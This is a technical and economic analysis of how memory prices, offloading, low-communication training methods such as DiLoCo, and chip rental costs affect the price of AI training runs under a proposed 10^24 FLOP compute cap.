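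Small buyers pay more. Burke, Williams and Thang (2026), in *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*, found that 512 GB of server-type DDR5, which sold for about $4,200 before the shortage, was on sale for $23,811, or $46.50 per gigabyte. At this price, the 1.5 TB in MegaTrain's largest test would cost about $71,000, compared with $8,000 to $18,000 at the prices in the MegaTrain paper.

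Offloading nonetheless remains the cheaper way to start, because nobody can buy HBM for a server without buying the chips attached to it. Getting 1.5 TB of HBM requires 11 H200s, which would cost $275,000 to $330,000 at the $25,000 to $30,000 per chip assumed earlier. One H200 and 1.5 TB of retail DRAM cost about $100,000. But the 11 chips would do 11 times as much arithmetic, so each operation would cost the developer less than half as much, and the run itself would cost less than it would with offloading.

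Servers with this much memory may also become harder to find. TrendForce expects the supply of server memory modules to grow by only 15 to 20 percent in 2027. To save money, cloud companies and server makers are replacing some 96 GB and 128 GB modules with 32 GB and 64 GB ones, which leaves less room for a large model on each server.

Solid-state drives are far cheaper, at about 10 cents per gigabyte according to the MegaTrain paper, but they deliver only 5 to 14 GB/s. Yuan and colleagues ran Ratel, a system that offloads to such drives, on a GH200, and it never exceeded 11 trillion FLOP/s. They suspect the drives were the bottleneck.

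### Smaller optimizer values

A developer can also shrink the model state instead of moving it. DeepSeek-V3 is the best evidence that this works in pretraining. Its training run stored Adam's averages in 16 bits, which cut the state from 17 to 13 bytes per parameter, about a quarter. Muon saves a similar amount by keeping only one average per weight.

Unlike offloading, storing optimizer values in fewer bits requires no extra transfers or larger batches, and the two methods can be combined. If MegaTrain stored Adam's averages in 16 bits, its minimum memory use would fall from 12 to 8 bytes per parameter, and 1.5 TB of host memory could hold a model with about 190 billion parameters instead of 125 billion. Yuan and colleagues did not test whether this would reduce accuracy, and MegaTrain keeps no 32-bit weights as a safeguard.

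### Chips without HBM

Graphics cards use GDDR, a type of DRAM that sits on the circuit board around the processor. The MegaTrain tests suggest that GDDR is fast enough for training on a processor of moderate speed. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the RTX A6000 reached 37 percent of its peak speed with GDDR, and the A100 reached 39 percent with HBM. The A6000's peak speed is half the A100's, so it needs less bandwidth. A developer can therefore avoid HBM by using a larger number of slower chips, but this requires more servers, more power and more connections between chips.

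The GH200 uses low-power DRAM (LPDDR), the kind found in phones, as host memory, and the MegaTrain results show that it works well in that role. Replacing HBM with it would be harder. By Ma and Patterson's rough figures, matching the bandwidth of one HBM4 stack would take 32 LPDDR5 modules, which would hold ten times as much data but use 96 watts instead of 40. A chip with eight stacks would need 256 modules.

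Pretraining might not need all of an H100's memory bandwidth. With a quarter of it, the GPU would need about 1,200 tokens per copy of the weights to stay compute-bound, and a typical pretraining batch supplies many times that. But the work between matrix products would slow down, and for DeepSeek-V3 that work already takes more than half the time.

Neither GDDR nor LPDDR avoids the shortage. 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, reports that makers are phasing out the older GDDR6 and that AI chips account for most of the growth in demand for GDDR7. Server memory takes up the most advanced production lines, which limits GDDR7 output and leaves phone makers short of LPDDR.

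SRAM does not depend on DRAM makers. At around 80 TB/s it is also much faster than HBM, but an H200 has only about 50 to 112 MB of it. The 840 GB state of a 70-billion-parameter model would fill the SRAM of at least 7,500 such chips. Ma and Patterson, writing about serving models to users, point out that Cerebras and Groq had to add external DRAM to their SRAM-only designs. Training needs the extra memory even more, because it stores several times as many bytes per weight. Once the weights are in external DRAM, an SRAM-based chip also needs batches large enough to keep it computing while the weights transfer.

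## DiLoCo and INTELLECT-1: training over slow connections

Developers can also train models without fast connections between servers, though this usually takes more memory. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports training a 72-billion-parameter model on servers that exchanged data over the ordinary internet. The run used almost 5 × 10^23 FLOP, so a run near the proposed cap probably doesn't need expensive networks between servers. The method builds on DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which gives each group of chips a full copy of the model so that the groups rarely need to communicate.

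### What ordinary training sends

At every step of ordinary data-parallel training, each group of chips computes gradients from its own share of the batch. The groups then average their gradients and make the same weight update, which keeps their copies of the model identical.

The gradients of a model with 10 billion parameters take up 40 GB at 32 bits each. The groups usually form a ring, and each sends the next one nearly 40 GB to add up the gradients, then nearly 40 GB more to pass on the totals. Each group therefore sends and receives almost 80 GB per step. This takes 0.2 seconds on a fast data-center network at 3.2 terabits per second, 160 seconds at 4 gigabits per second, and over 21 minutes at 500 megabits per second.

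In *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) trained a 10-billion-parameter model on servers across three continents, with connections that ranged between those two slower speeds. Each step took about 23 seconds of computing. Even at the faster of those speeds, exchanging gradients at every step would have taken about 170 days in total, whereas the whole run took 42 days.

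### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo replaces the exchange at every step with an occasional one:

1. All groups start from the same shared weights.
2. Each group trains alone on its own data for many steps, often 30 to 500, with an ordinary optimizer such as Adam.
3. Each group calculates how far its weights have moved from the shared ones, and the groups average these changes.
4. A second, "outer" optimizer treats the average as a gradient and updates the shared weights. Every group then starts again from the result.

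The outer optimizer uses Nesterov momentum, which carries part of the earlier updates into the next one. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) found that this worked much better than simply averaging the weights.

In DiLoCo's main experiment, eight groups trained a model with 150 million parameters and synchronized every 500 steps, which cut communication 500-fold. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data-parallel training on the same amount of data. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. DiLoCo's loss was about 0.7 percent lower. Ordinary training with small batches and eight times as many updates did better, at 14.72, but would have taken eight times as long. Perplexity was only 2.9 percent higher with 1,000 steps between synchronizations than with 50.

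### INTELLECT-1

In late 2024, the startup Prime Intellect and its partners tested DiLoCo on a much larger model, INTELLECT-1. It has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Thirty contributors provided servers with eight H100s each. Up to 14 servers took part at once, in up to eight data centers across North America, Europe and Asia.

The servers synchronized every 100 steps and sent their changes in 8 bits instead of 32, which together cut traffic 400-fold. The table shows how distance affected the run.

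| Location of servers | Median time to synchronize | Share of time spent computing | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synchronization | none | 100% | 43.3% |
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| Three continents | 469 seconds | 83.0% | 36.0% |

Even the global setup came close to the 39 percent of 16-bit peak that DeepSeek reached in a single cluster, although DeepSeek's sparse model was harder to train efficiently. The effect on quality is less clear, because Jaghouar and colleagues did not train the same model in the ordinary way for comparison. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5 percent. Meta's first Llama models, trained on about as many tokens, scored 35.1 percent with 7 billion parameters and 46.9 percent with 13 billion.

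### Almost half of 10^24 FLOP

Covenant-72B took about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1. Up to 20 groups contributed at a time, each with at least eight B200s, and they trained the model on 1.1 trillion tokens. Sending every weight change would have been too slow at that size, so each group sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096. Each one took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position. The group added the changes it hadn't sent to those of the next round. This made each message 146 times smaller than a full set of 32-bit changes.

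Lidin and colleagues report that groups computed for 20 minutes and then synchronized for 70 seconds, so they spent 94.5 percent of their time computing. The synchronization time is hard to reconcile with the stated download limit of 500 megabits per second. Each group's message was about 2 GB, and downloading 20 of them at that speed would take over ten minutes. The reported time would roughly fit if the limit applied to each chip instead of each server. If it applied to each server, the groups would have spent only about two-thirds of their time computing.

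Based on the reported times, each B200 performed about 500 trillion FLOP per second, a little over a fifth of its 16-bit peak. Most of the shortfall occurred inside the servers, not in the connections between them. At this speed, 32 such servers could complete 10^24 FLOP in 90 days.

The model is about as good as older models trained in single clusters. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. It did worse on several other tests, and differences in training data make the comparison rough.

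Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) finds that the compute used in decentralized training projects has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. The remaining factor of two is small compared with that growth.

### The effect on model quality

The most thorough scaling study is by Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of up to 10 billion parameters with DiLoCo, synchronizing every 30 steps, and with ordinary data-parallel training. Their largest runs took about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, about an eightieth of the cap. The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was with DiLoCo.

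| Parameters | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The penalty shrinks as models get larger, but with four groups it stayed at about 0.3 percent from 2.4 billion parameters upward. The outer optimizer also improved results slightly with only one group, so some of DiLoCo's advantage with two groups doesn't come from dividing the work.

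Small differences in loss can correspond to a lot of compute. The 1.1 percent penalty for eight groups is equivalent to training with about 20 percent less compute, and the 0.3 percent penalty for four groups to about 6 percent less, according to the study's own fit of loss to model size. Epoch AI is more pessimistic, estimating that eight groups need 1.5 times as much compute as one group for the same result, and that 10,000 groups would need about six times as much. On the same trend, 32 groups would need about twice as much.

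A developer can make up for this lost quality by training longer, unless a cap prevents the run from using more operations. A developer who wanted the best legal model would therefore prefer a few large groups to many small ones. With four groups of 64 B200s, for example, the loss would be small, but each group would need a fast network among its eight servers.

Sparse models, which a cap favors, are also harder to train this way because the traffic depends on all the parameters, while the computing time depends only on the active ones. Charles and colleagues simulated a model of DeepSeek-V3's size that synchronized every 100 steps. Without compression, it needed 4.3 gigabits per second to spend half its time computing and 72 gigabits per second to spend 95 percent. Compression like Covenant's would greatly reduce the bandwidth needed, but nobody has published such a run with a sparse model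 this large.

### Extra copies take extra memory

An ordinary cluster can split one copy of the model state across all its chips. With DiLoCo, each group of chips needs its own copy. Each group also needs the last shared weights, the outer optimizer's momentum and the changes it is about to send. Stored in 32 bits, these three add 12 bytes per parameter, nearly as much as the model state itself.

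At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, each INTELLECT-1 server held 160 GB of model state, for a total of 2.2 TB across 14 servers. Jaghouar and colleagues kept the outer optimizer's values, another 120 GB per server, in host memory. The extra copies of the model state added little expense because the servers' 112 chips already had 9 TB of HBM, most of which would otherwise have been empty.

Covenant-72B came much closer to the limit. At 16 bytes per parameter, its state takes 1,150 GB, and eight B200s have about 1,500 GB. The buffer of unsent changes would add 288 GB, leaving almost no room for activations, so the servers moved it to host memory while they computed. A server with eight H100s, at 640 GB, could not have held the state. Twenty groups together held about 23 TB of state, whereas one cluster would have needed 1.15 TB.

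Host memory was cheap when Prime Intellect designed this approach, but it no longer is. In Covenant's method, the shared weights and the buffer take up 576 GB per server if both are stored at 32-bit precision. At estimated late-2026 contract prices, that much server DRAM would cost $14,000 to $19,000.

Trading more memory for less communication gets worse with sparse models and faster chips. Four groups training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size would need 35 TB for their four copies of the model state. Holding them would take at least 440 H800s, though 375 could reach the cap in 90 days. It would take 124 Rubins, though 15 would be fast enough. But a developer with Rubins would have little reason to use DiLoCo, since a single copy fits on 31 of them in one rack, where NVLink already connects them. Low-communication training is more useful to people who want to combine older chips in several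 places.

Some newer methods store less at each site. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes one for mixture-of-experts models, in which each site updates only some of the experts. This reduces memory use and cuts traffic by up to a third. The largest model tested had 9 billion parameters, so the results are far from showing that the method works near the cap.

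### Splitting the model between sites

Sites can avoid holding extra copies of the model by dividing up its layers. Each site processes its own layers and sends the resulting activations to the next site, and the gradients then pass back through the sites in reverse order. If eight sites split the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples evenly, each would hold 140 GB of model state instead of 1,120 GB.

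However, the sites must then exchange data constantly. In a model with a width of 8,192 and 16-bit numbers, each token adds 16 KB of traffic in each direction at every boundary between sites. Eight H100s at 40 percent of their peak speed would process about 60,000 tokens per second through their ten layers, so each link would have to carry about 8 gigabits per second each way, twice the speed of INTELLECT-1's best connections. Larger models need less bandwidth relative to their computation, since doubling the width doubles the traffic but quadruples the arithmetic. The startup Pluralis has also compressed activations up to 100-fold, according to Epoch AI.

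Distance also adds delay. If a message takes 50 milliseconds to travel between neighboring sites, a sequence spends 0.7 seconds in transit through all eight sites and back. Each site works on a sequence for only 0.03 seconds, so it would be idle most of the time if it waited for each one to return. It can stay busy by working on about 20 more sequences in the meantime. With full recomputation, the stored layer inputs for those sequences take up only about 7 GB, so for large batches the delay matters much less than the bandwidth.

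Failures are a bigger problem when a model is split across sites than in DiLoCo. When a DiLoCo group drops out, the others can usually continue with less data, although INTELLECT-1's team had to go back to a saved version after losing four of 12 servers at once. When a site in a split model drops out, its layers are missing until another site takes over. *Agora* (2026) notes that Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama run, in a conventional cluster, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, lets groups continue without waiting for slow or failed ones. In its simulations with 150,000 chips, using 16 such groups raised the share of useful time from 88 to 99 percent. A capped run would gain much less, because 256 chips would have a failure only every 34 hours at the rate Google assumed, one per chip per year.

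The largest split model so far is Macrocosmos's Orion-100B. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* reports that 48 single A100s in five US data centers trained the 100-billion-parameter model at about 65 percent of the speed of a centralized run. The run is probably the largest decentralized one only by parameter count, though the article calls it the largest ever without that qualification. If a centralized run reached 45 percent of peak, Orion's chips would perform about 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP in 90 days, a fourteenth of Covenant-72B's total. They would need about seven years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

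Splitting the model makes it much cheaper to take part. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* puts the cost of a Covenant server at about $50 per hour, while a single A100 costs $1.25 per hour. But the A100 is far slower, and at the speeds estimated above, each operation costs about the same on either. Pluralis went further toward ordinary hardware, training a 7.5-billion-parameter model over the internet on more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards.

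### Reinforcement learning over slow connections

Reinforcement learning suits scattered chips better than pretraining does. The chips that generate answers send back only text, which takes very little bandwidth. They occasionally have to download new weights, which take up 64 GB for a 32-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter. But they can keep generating with the old weights during the download.

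According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, in this way. The generating machines used four times as much compute as those doing the learning. A developer could therefore keep the learning chips in one place and rent most of the others wherever they are available.

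## The price of a run under a 10^24 FLOP cap

At current prices, a training run of 10^24 FLOP uses up about $320,000 worth of Nvidia B200 chips, and HBM accounts for only $18,000 of that. If everything in the chip except memory became ten times cheaper, the run would use up $48,000 worth of chips at this year's memory prices, with memory making up 38 percent of the cost. At the memory prices forecast for 2027, it would use up $76,000 worth, with memory making up 60 percent. Expensive memory could therefore slow the fall in the price of a capped run, but it could not keep the price near today's level. Renting the same chips currently costs over $2 million, largely because they are scarce.

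### The cost model

The cost of a run depends on how many chip-hours it takes and what each hour costs:

chip-hours = total FLOP / (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600)

hourly hardware cost = (memory cost + all other chip cost) / hours of service

Multiplying the two gives the amortized cost, which is the part of the chips' purchase price that the run uses up.

The B200 has unusually good public cost data. Its peak 16-bit speed is 2,500 trillion FLOP per second. The calculations below assume a utilization of 40 percent, close to the 42 percent that Nvidia's figure for training DeepSeek-V3 implies. Each chip then performs 10^15 FLOP per second, and a run at the cap takes:

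10^24 / (2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600) = 278,000 chip-hours

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* cites selling prices of $30,000 to $40,000 per chip. In 2026, the consultancy IntuitionLabs cited an estimate of $30,000 to $50,000. A $40,000 chip that lasts five years and is in use 80 percent of the time provides about 35,000 hours at $1.14 each. The run takes about as many hours as eight such chips provide over their lifetimes.

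The lifespan of the chips affects the cost of the run more than the price of memory does. If the chips lasted only three years, the run would cost about $530,000 instead of $320,000. Epoch AI finds a similar effect for a one-gigawatt data center, which costs about $8.5 billion a year. That would rise to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted three years and fall to $7 billion if it lasted seven. Epoch AI's figures include the cost of capital, which the simple model here leaves out. In its calculation, servers cost 24 percent of their purchase price each year, compared with 20 percent here, so including capital costs would add about a fifth to the cost of the run.

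### Checking MIRI's million dollars

MIRI estimated that a run at its 10^24 FLOP limit would cost around a million dollars. It calculated that 16 H100s would take 730 days, or about 280,000 chip-hours, to reach that limit, assuming each chip runs at its full 16-bit speed or at half of its 8-bit speed. At that speed, a million dollars would pay for the run at about $3.60 per chip-hour.

H100s were much cheaper to rent when MIRI published its draft. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, an H100 rented for a year cost $1.70 per hour in October 2025. But few developers reach the speed MIRI assumed. At 40 percent of 16-bit peak, the run takes about 700,000 H100-hours, which would have cost $1.2 million. MIRI's estimate was about right for late 2025 because the speed and hourly price it assumed were both high, and the two roughly cancelled out.

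The same run now costs more. SemiAnalysis's hourly price rose to $2.35 by March 2026. In October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised price of $3.53, while customers were paying $2.74. At that rate, 700,000 hours cost $1.9 million.

### HBM as a share of production cost

Epoch AI estimates that HBM's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52 percent in the first quarter of 2024 to 63 percent in the last quarter of 2025. The estimate covers chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Advanced packaging fell from 19 to 15 percent, and auxiliary parts, such as power-delivery hardware, fell from 15 to about 10 percent. Processor dies stayed at 13 to 14 percent.

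Varying only the cost of HBM puts its share at 48 to 56 percent for early 2024 and 60 to 67 percent for late 2025. Setting HBM to one extreme and every other component to the opposite extreme widens the ranges to 42 to 62 percent and 54 to 73 percent. These ranges overlap, but it is unlikely that every estimate is wrong in the direction that would hide an increase. An error in the price of HBM would also probably shift both shares in the same direction, so the increase is fairly certain.

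Much of the increase came from putting more memory on each chip. An H100 has 80 GB of HBM, while the B300, a later version of the B200, has 288 GB. By the end of 2025, the B300 made up 63 percent of Nvidia's unit sales, according to Epoch AI. Total spending on components grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of that growth.

These are shares of what it costs to make a chip. A buyer pays several times as much, as the B200 shows:

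| | Cost | Share of production cost | Share of a $40,000 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM, 192 GB | $2,900 | 45% | 7% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% | 3% |
| Parts lost in failed packaging | $1,000 | 16% | 3% |
| Processor dies | $900 | 14% | 2% |
| Auxiliary parts | $500 | 8% | 1% |
| Nvidia's gross margin | $33,600 | | 84% |

The margin pays for chip design and software as well as Nvidia's profit. Nvidia earns a lower margin than this on most B200s because it sells them in servers and racks, whose other components probably have lower margins. Its company-wide margin is about 75 percent.

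HBM accounts for 45 percent of the B200's production cost but 63 percent of all component spending, partly because most chips sold in late 2025 were B300s, which have 50 percent more memory. The two figures also count packaging losses differently. When packaging fails, neither the processor nor its HBM can be recovered. The B200 breakdown lists these losses separately, while the 63 percent figure counts the lost HBM as memory spending. Counting it that way for the B200 raises memory's share of production cost to about 57 percent.

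Epoch AI priced the B200's memory at $14 to $17 per gigabyte. According to TrendForce (2025), early contracts for 2026 were cheaper because Nvidia began negotiating in May 2025, when buyers still had more bargaining power. If HBM cost $30 per gigabyte, roughly the average forecast for 2027, it would make up 73 percent of the cost of producing a B200 but only about 13 percent of the chip's price.

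Companies that design their own chips avoid most of this margin. Google and Amazon pay the production cost plus a manufacturing partner's markup, so memory makes up a larger share of what they pay. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e gave 3.3 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB200, the rack version of the B200, when Epoch AI priced each at its cost to the first owner. A newcomer renting TPUs from Google would also pay Google's margin.

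### Performance per dollar before and after 2025

Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 percent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after adjusting for inflation (90 percent confidence interval: 36 to 66 percent). At that rate, the hardware cost of a fixed number of operations halves every 1.7 years. But performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips replaced older ones.

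The measure multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each operation. The result is the same at every precision for the H100 and B200, but for Rubin it is more than twice as high at 4 bits as at 16. If Epoch AI scores newer chips by their low-precision speeds, future gains on this measure will overstate how much cheaper 16-bit training has become.

Prices have risen since the series ended in late 2025. Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026) carries a Bloomberg report that servers with Nvidia chips will in many cases cost over 15 percent more from early 2027 because of the cost of memory. The increase depends on the chip generation and the amount of memory.

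The size of the increase suggests how Nvidia passes on its costs. If HBM rose from $12 to $30 per gigabyte, a B200 would cost about $3,500 more to make, or 9 percent of its price. To keep a 75 percent margin, Nvidia would have to raise the price by four times that amount, or 35 percent. The increase of just over 15 percent is closer to the 9 percent that would cover only the extra HBM cost, especially since these servers also contain ordinary DRAM, which has become more expensive too. The calculations below therefore add the extra memory cost to the chip's price without a markup.

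GPU rental prices have risen much faster. The cloud company Nebius raised its prices by 17 to 21 percent on October 1, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. The table compares Nebius's prices with the median advertised prices for November in Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* and the implied market prices for November 28 in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

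| Dollars per chip-hour | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius, until September 2026 | 3.85 | 4.50 | 7.15 | 7.85 |
| Nebius, from October 2026 | 4.50 | 5.40 | 8.50 | 9.50 |
| Median advertised price, November | | | 7.99 | 9.32 |
| Implied price, November 28 | 2.95 | 6.88 | 9.52 | 10.85 |

A B200 was far cheaper to rent in the spring. The investor Tunguz reports that its spot rent rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April. Among older chips, Sarı's median for models from 2020 to 2023 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60 between October 2024 and November 2026, and the median for still older models fell from $1.77 to $1.06.

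The cost of memory explains little of this. A rise in HBM prices from $12 to $30 per gigabyte would add about 10 cents to the hourly cost of a B200, while Nebius raised its price by $1.35. Renters are paying mainly for the shortage of chips. For them, the trend of 49 percent more performance per dollar each year has therefore at least paused. An H100 rented today gives about 40 percent less computing per dollar than in October 2025.

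### Runs of 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

The scenarios use three prices for the B200's 192 GB of HBM:

- **$12 per gigabyte** is the current contract price of HBM3E, the type the B200 uses, as reported in Eastmoney's *三星下一代高带宽内存HBM4至少涨价200%* (2026).
- **$30 per gigabyte** is roughly TrendForce's forecast of the average price of all HBM in 2027. HBM3E alone should cost about $19, but newer chips use HBM4.
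- **$58 per gigabyte** is the spot price of HBM3E reported in August.

HBM prices for 2027 are uncertain. In August, TrendForce (2026) expected contract prices to rise by 70 to 140 percent, which would put the average at about $23 to $32 per gigabyte. Hart (2026), in *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027*, relays a Korean report that the price of a 36 GB stack of HBM4 could rise from $600 to $1,300, about $36 per gigabyte.

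At $12 per gigabyte, the memory in a $40,000 B200 costs $2,300 and everything else costs $37,700. The model first varies the price of memory while keeping that $37,700 fixed, then cuts the $37,700 tenfold. The table gives the amortized hardware cost of each run, with memory's part in parentheses.

| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200-hours | 278,000 | 2.8 million | 28 million |
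| B200s to finish in 90 days | 129 | 1,290 | 12,900 |
| **Today's non-memory cost** | | | |
| HBM at $12 | $317,000 ($18,000) | $3.2 million ($180,000) | $32 million ($1.8 million) |
| HBM at $30 | $345,000 ($46,000) | $3.4 million ($460,000) | $34 million ($4.6 million) |
| HBM at $58 | $388,000 ($88,000) | $3.9 million ($880,000) | $39 million ($8.8 million) |
| **Non-memory cost cut tenfold** | | | |
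| HBM at $12 | $48,000 ($18,000) | $480,000 ($180,000) | $4.8 million ($1.8 million) |
| HBM at $30 | $76,000 ($46,000) | $760,000 ($460,000) | $7.6 million ($4.6 million) |
| HBM at $58 | $118,000 ($88,000) | $1.2 million ($880,000) | $12 million ($8.8 million) |

At the 2027 price, a run at the cap would use up $46,000 worth of HBM, so the hardware would cost at least that much even if everything else were free. Many small firms and university groups could afford this. At 10^26 FLOP the minimum is $4.6 million, which far fewer could pay.

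A tenfold cut would bring the non-memory cost down to $3,800 per chip, close to the $3,500 that Epoch AI's breakdown gives for making everything except the HBM. Competition could achieve most of this cut without any improvement in the chips, by pushing Nvidia's prices toward its production costs.

The scenarios also assume that future chips will have the same ratio of memory to speed as the B200. For 16-bit training, that ratio has been roughly constant since 2022. For every quadrillion FLOP per second, the H100 has 81 GB, the B200 about 77 GB and Rubin 72 GB. At 8 bits, Rubin has only 16 GB, compared with 40 GB for the H100. A developer who can train at low precision would therefore pay for much less memory per operation than the table suggests.

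### When memory becomes half the cost

Memory makes up the same share of the hardware cost for all three sizes of run, because a larger run uses more of the same chips. The last column shows how far the non-memory cost would have to fall for memory to make up half of the total.

| HBM price per gigabyte | HBM per chip | Share at today's non-memory cost | Share after a tenfold cut | Fall needed for memory to be half |
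|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | $2,300 | 6% | 38% | 16-fold |
| $30 | $5,800 | 13% | 60% | 6.5-fold |
| $58 | $11,100 | 23% | 75% | 3.4-fold |

If non-memory costs fell at the rate implied by a 49 percent yearly gain, memory would make up half of the hardware cost in about seven years at $12 per gigabyte, just under five years at $30, and three years at $58. If non-memory costs stayed at today's level, HBM would have to cost $196 per gigabyte to make up half. After the tenfold cut in non-memory costs, it would have to cost only about $20, which is within TrendForce's forecast range for HBM3E next year.

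A run also has operating costs. IntuitionLabs cites an estimate that a rack with 72 of Nvidia's GB300 chips costs about $5 million to buy, $5.7 million to deploy, and $240,000 to $410,000 a year to run. At those rates, running the chips for 278,000 chip-hours would cost another $130,000 to $230,000. If non-memory chip costs fell tenfold, running the chips would cost more than buying them, and memory at $30 per gigabyte would make up about 15 to 22 percent of the total. Memory would dominate the cost of a capped run only if power, cooling and maintenance also became much cheaper.

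### A memory-bound reinforcement learning run

Utilization is much lower in memory-bound reinforcement learning, at 3 to 5 percent in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run. The table repeats the 10^24 FLOP case at 5 percent utilization, with HBM at $30 per gigabyte and the non-memory cost at today's level.

| | 40% utilization | 5% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| B200-hours | 278,000 | 2.2 million |
| Amortized hardware cost | $345,000 | $2.8 million |
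| Memory's part | $46,000 | $366,000 |
| B200s to finish in 90 days | 129 | 1,030 |
| HBM bill for those chips | $740,000 | $5.9 million |

Memory's share of the hardware cost stays at 13 percent, because a slower run occupies the processor and its memory for the same time. But that share excludes most of what memory adds to the cost of this run. The lower utilization adds $2.4 million, much of it for processors that are waiting for data. At the same utilization, further training of an existing model with the full 10^23 FLOP that MIRI's draft allows would cost about $280,000 in hardware.

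More memory bandwidth would speed up reinforcement learning, but it would not always be worth the price. Suppose generation takes 70 percent of the time and its speed depends entirely on bandwidth. Doubling the HBM on each chip, and with it the bandwidth, would shorten the run by 35 percent. At today's non-memory cost, this would raise the price of a chip by 13 percent and make the run 26 percent cheaper. After the tenfold cut in that cost, it would raise the price of a chip by 60 percent and make the run 4 percent more expensive. Once processors are cheap, a developer may therefore save money by letting them sit idle part of the time instead of buying more memory.

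### Buying and renting

A developer who buys chips must pay for all of their memory before training starts, although a 90-day run uses only about 6 percent of the chips' working life. The HBM bill for a fleet that finishes the run in 90 days is therefore about 16 times memory's share of the run's amortized cost.

| HBM bill for the fleet | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM at $12 | $300,000 | $3.0 million | $30 million |
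| HBM at $30 | $740,000 | $7.4 million | $74 million |
| HBM at $58 | $1.4 million | $14 million | $143 million |

With HBM at $30 per gigabyte, the 129 chips for a run at the cap would cost $5.6 million. If everything except the memory became ten times cheaper, they would cost $1.2 million, and memory would be 60 percent of that. Memory alone would keep the upfront cost above $740,000 for anyone who wanted to buy the chips and finish in 90 days. A buyer willing to wait a year would need only about a quarter as many chips.

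The 129 chips would also need 17 servers. IntuitionLabs cites $400,000 to $500,000 for a server with eight B200s, so the servers would cost $6.8 million to $8.5 million before networking. The fleet would also have to be registered, since it exceeds both the draft's arithmetic limit and the 1,280 GB memory limit that MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* announced in April 2026.

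Renting spreads the bill over the run, so the developer needs much less money to start. At Nebius's price of $8.50 per hour, 278,000 B200-hours cost $2.4 million, or about $790,000 a month. But the rent is high compared with the cost of owning the hardware. IntuitionLabs cites an ownership cost of $2.60 to $2.90 per hour of use for a GB300, while renting a B300, which uses the same generation of processor, costs $9 to $11 per hour.

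At today's rental prices, buying becomes cheaper than renting after nine or ten months of continuous use. Buying could be cheaper even for a single run if the developer could sell the servers afterward at close to the original price. That would be risky just before a compute cap took effect, because large companies might sell off their own chips at the same time. If used prices fell by more than about 30 percent during the run, renting would have been cheaper.

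The memory shortage indirectly accounts for part of the gap between rents and ownership costs, because a lack of HBM limits the supply of AI chips and lets their owners charge more. Nobody has measured how much of the gap comes from HBM rather than other limits, such as packaging and power. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that memory became a tighter limit than packaging during 2025. AI chip designers used 99 percent of advanced packaging capacity in the first quarter but only 84 percent in the last, while HBM became scarcer. If a rented B200 cost $2.75 per hour, roughly the ownership cost of a GB300, the capped run would cost about $760,000. The chip shortage therefore adds around $1.6 million, far more than the $18,000 of HBM that the run uses up.

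H200 rental prices show how much some customers will pay for memory. The H200 is an H100 with 61 GB more HBM and 43 percent more bandwidth. At $12 per gigabyte, the extra memory costs about $730, or 2 cents per hour of service. Yet an H200 rents for 90 cents an hour more than an H100 at Nebius, and for $3.93 more in EconoTimes' figures. The larger premium may be temporary, since the H200's price jumped 15 percent in one week.

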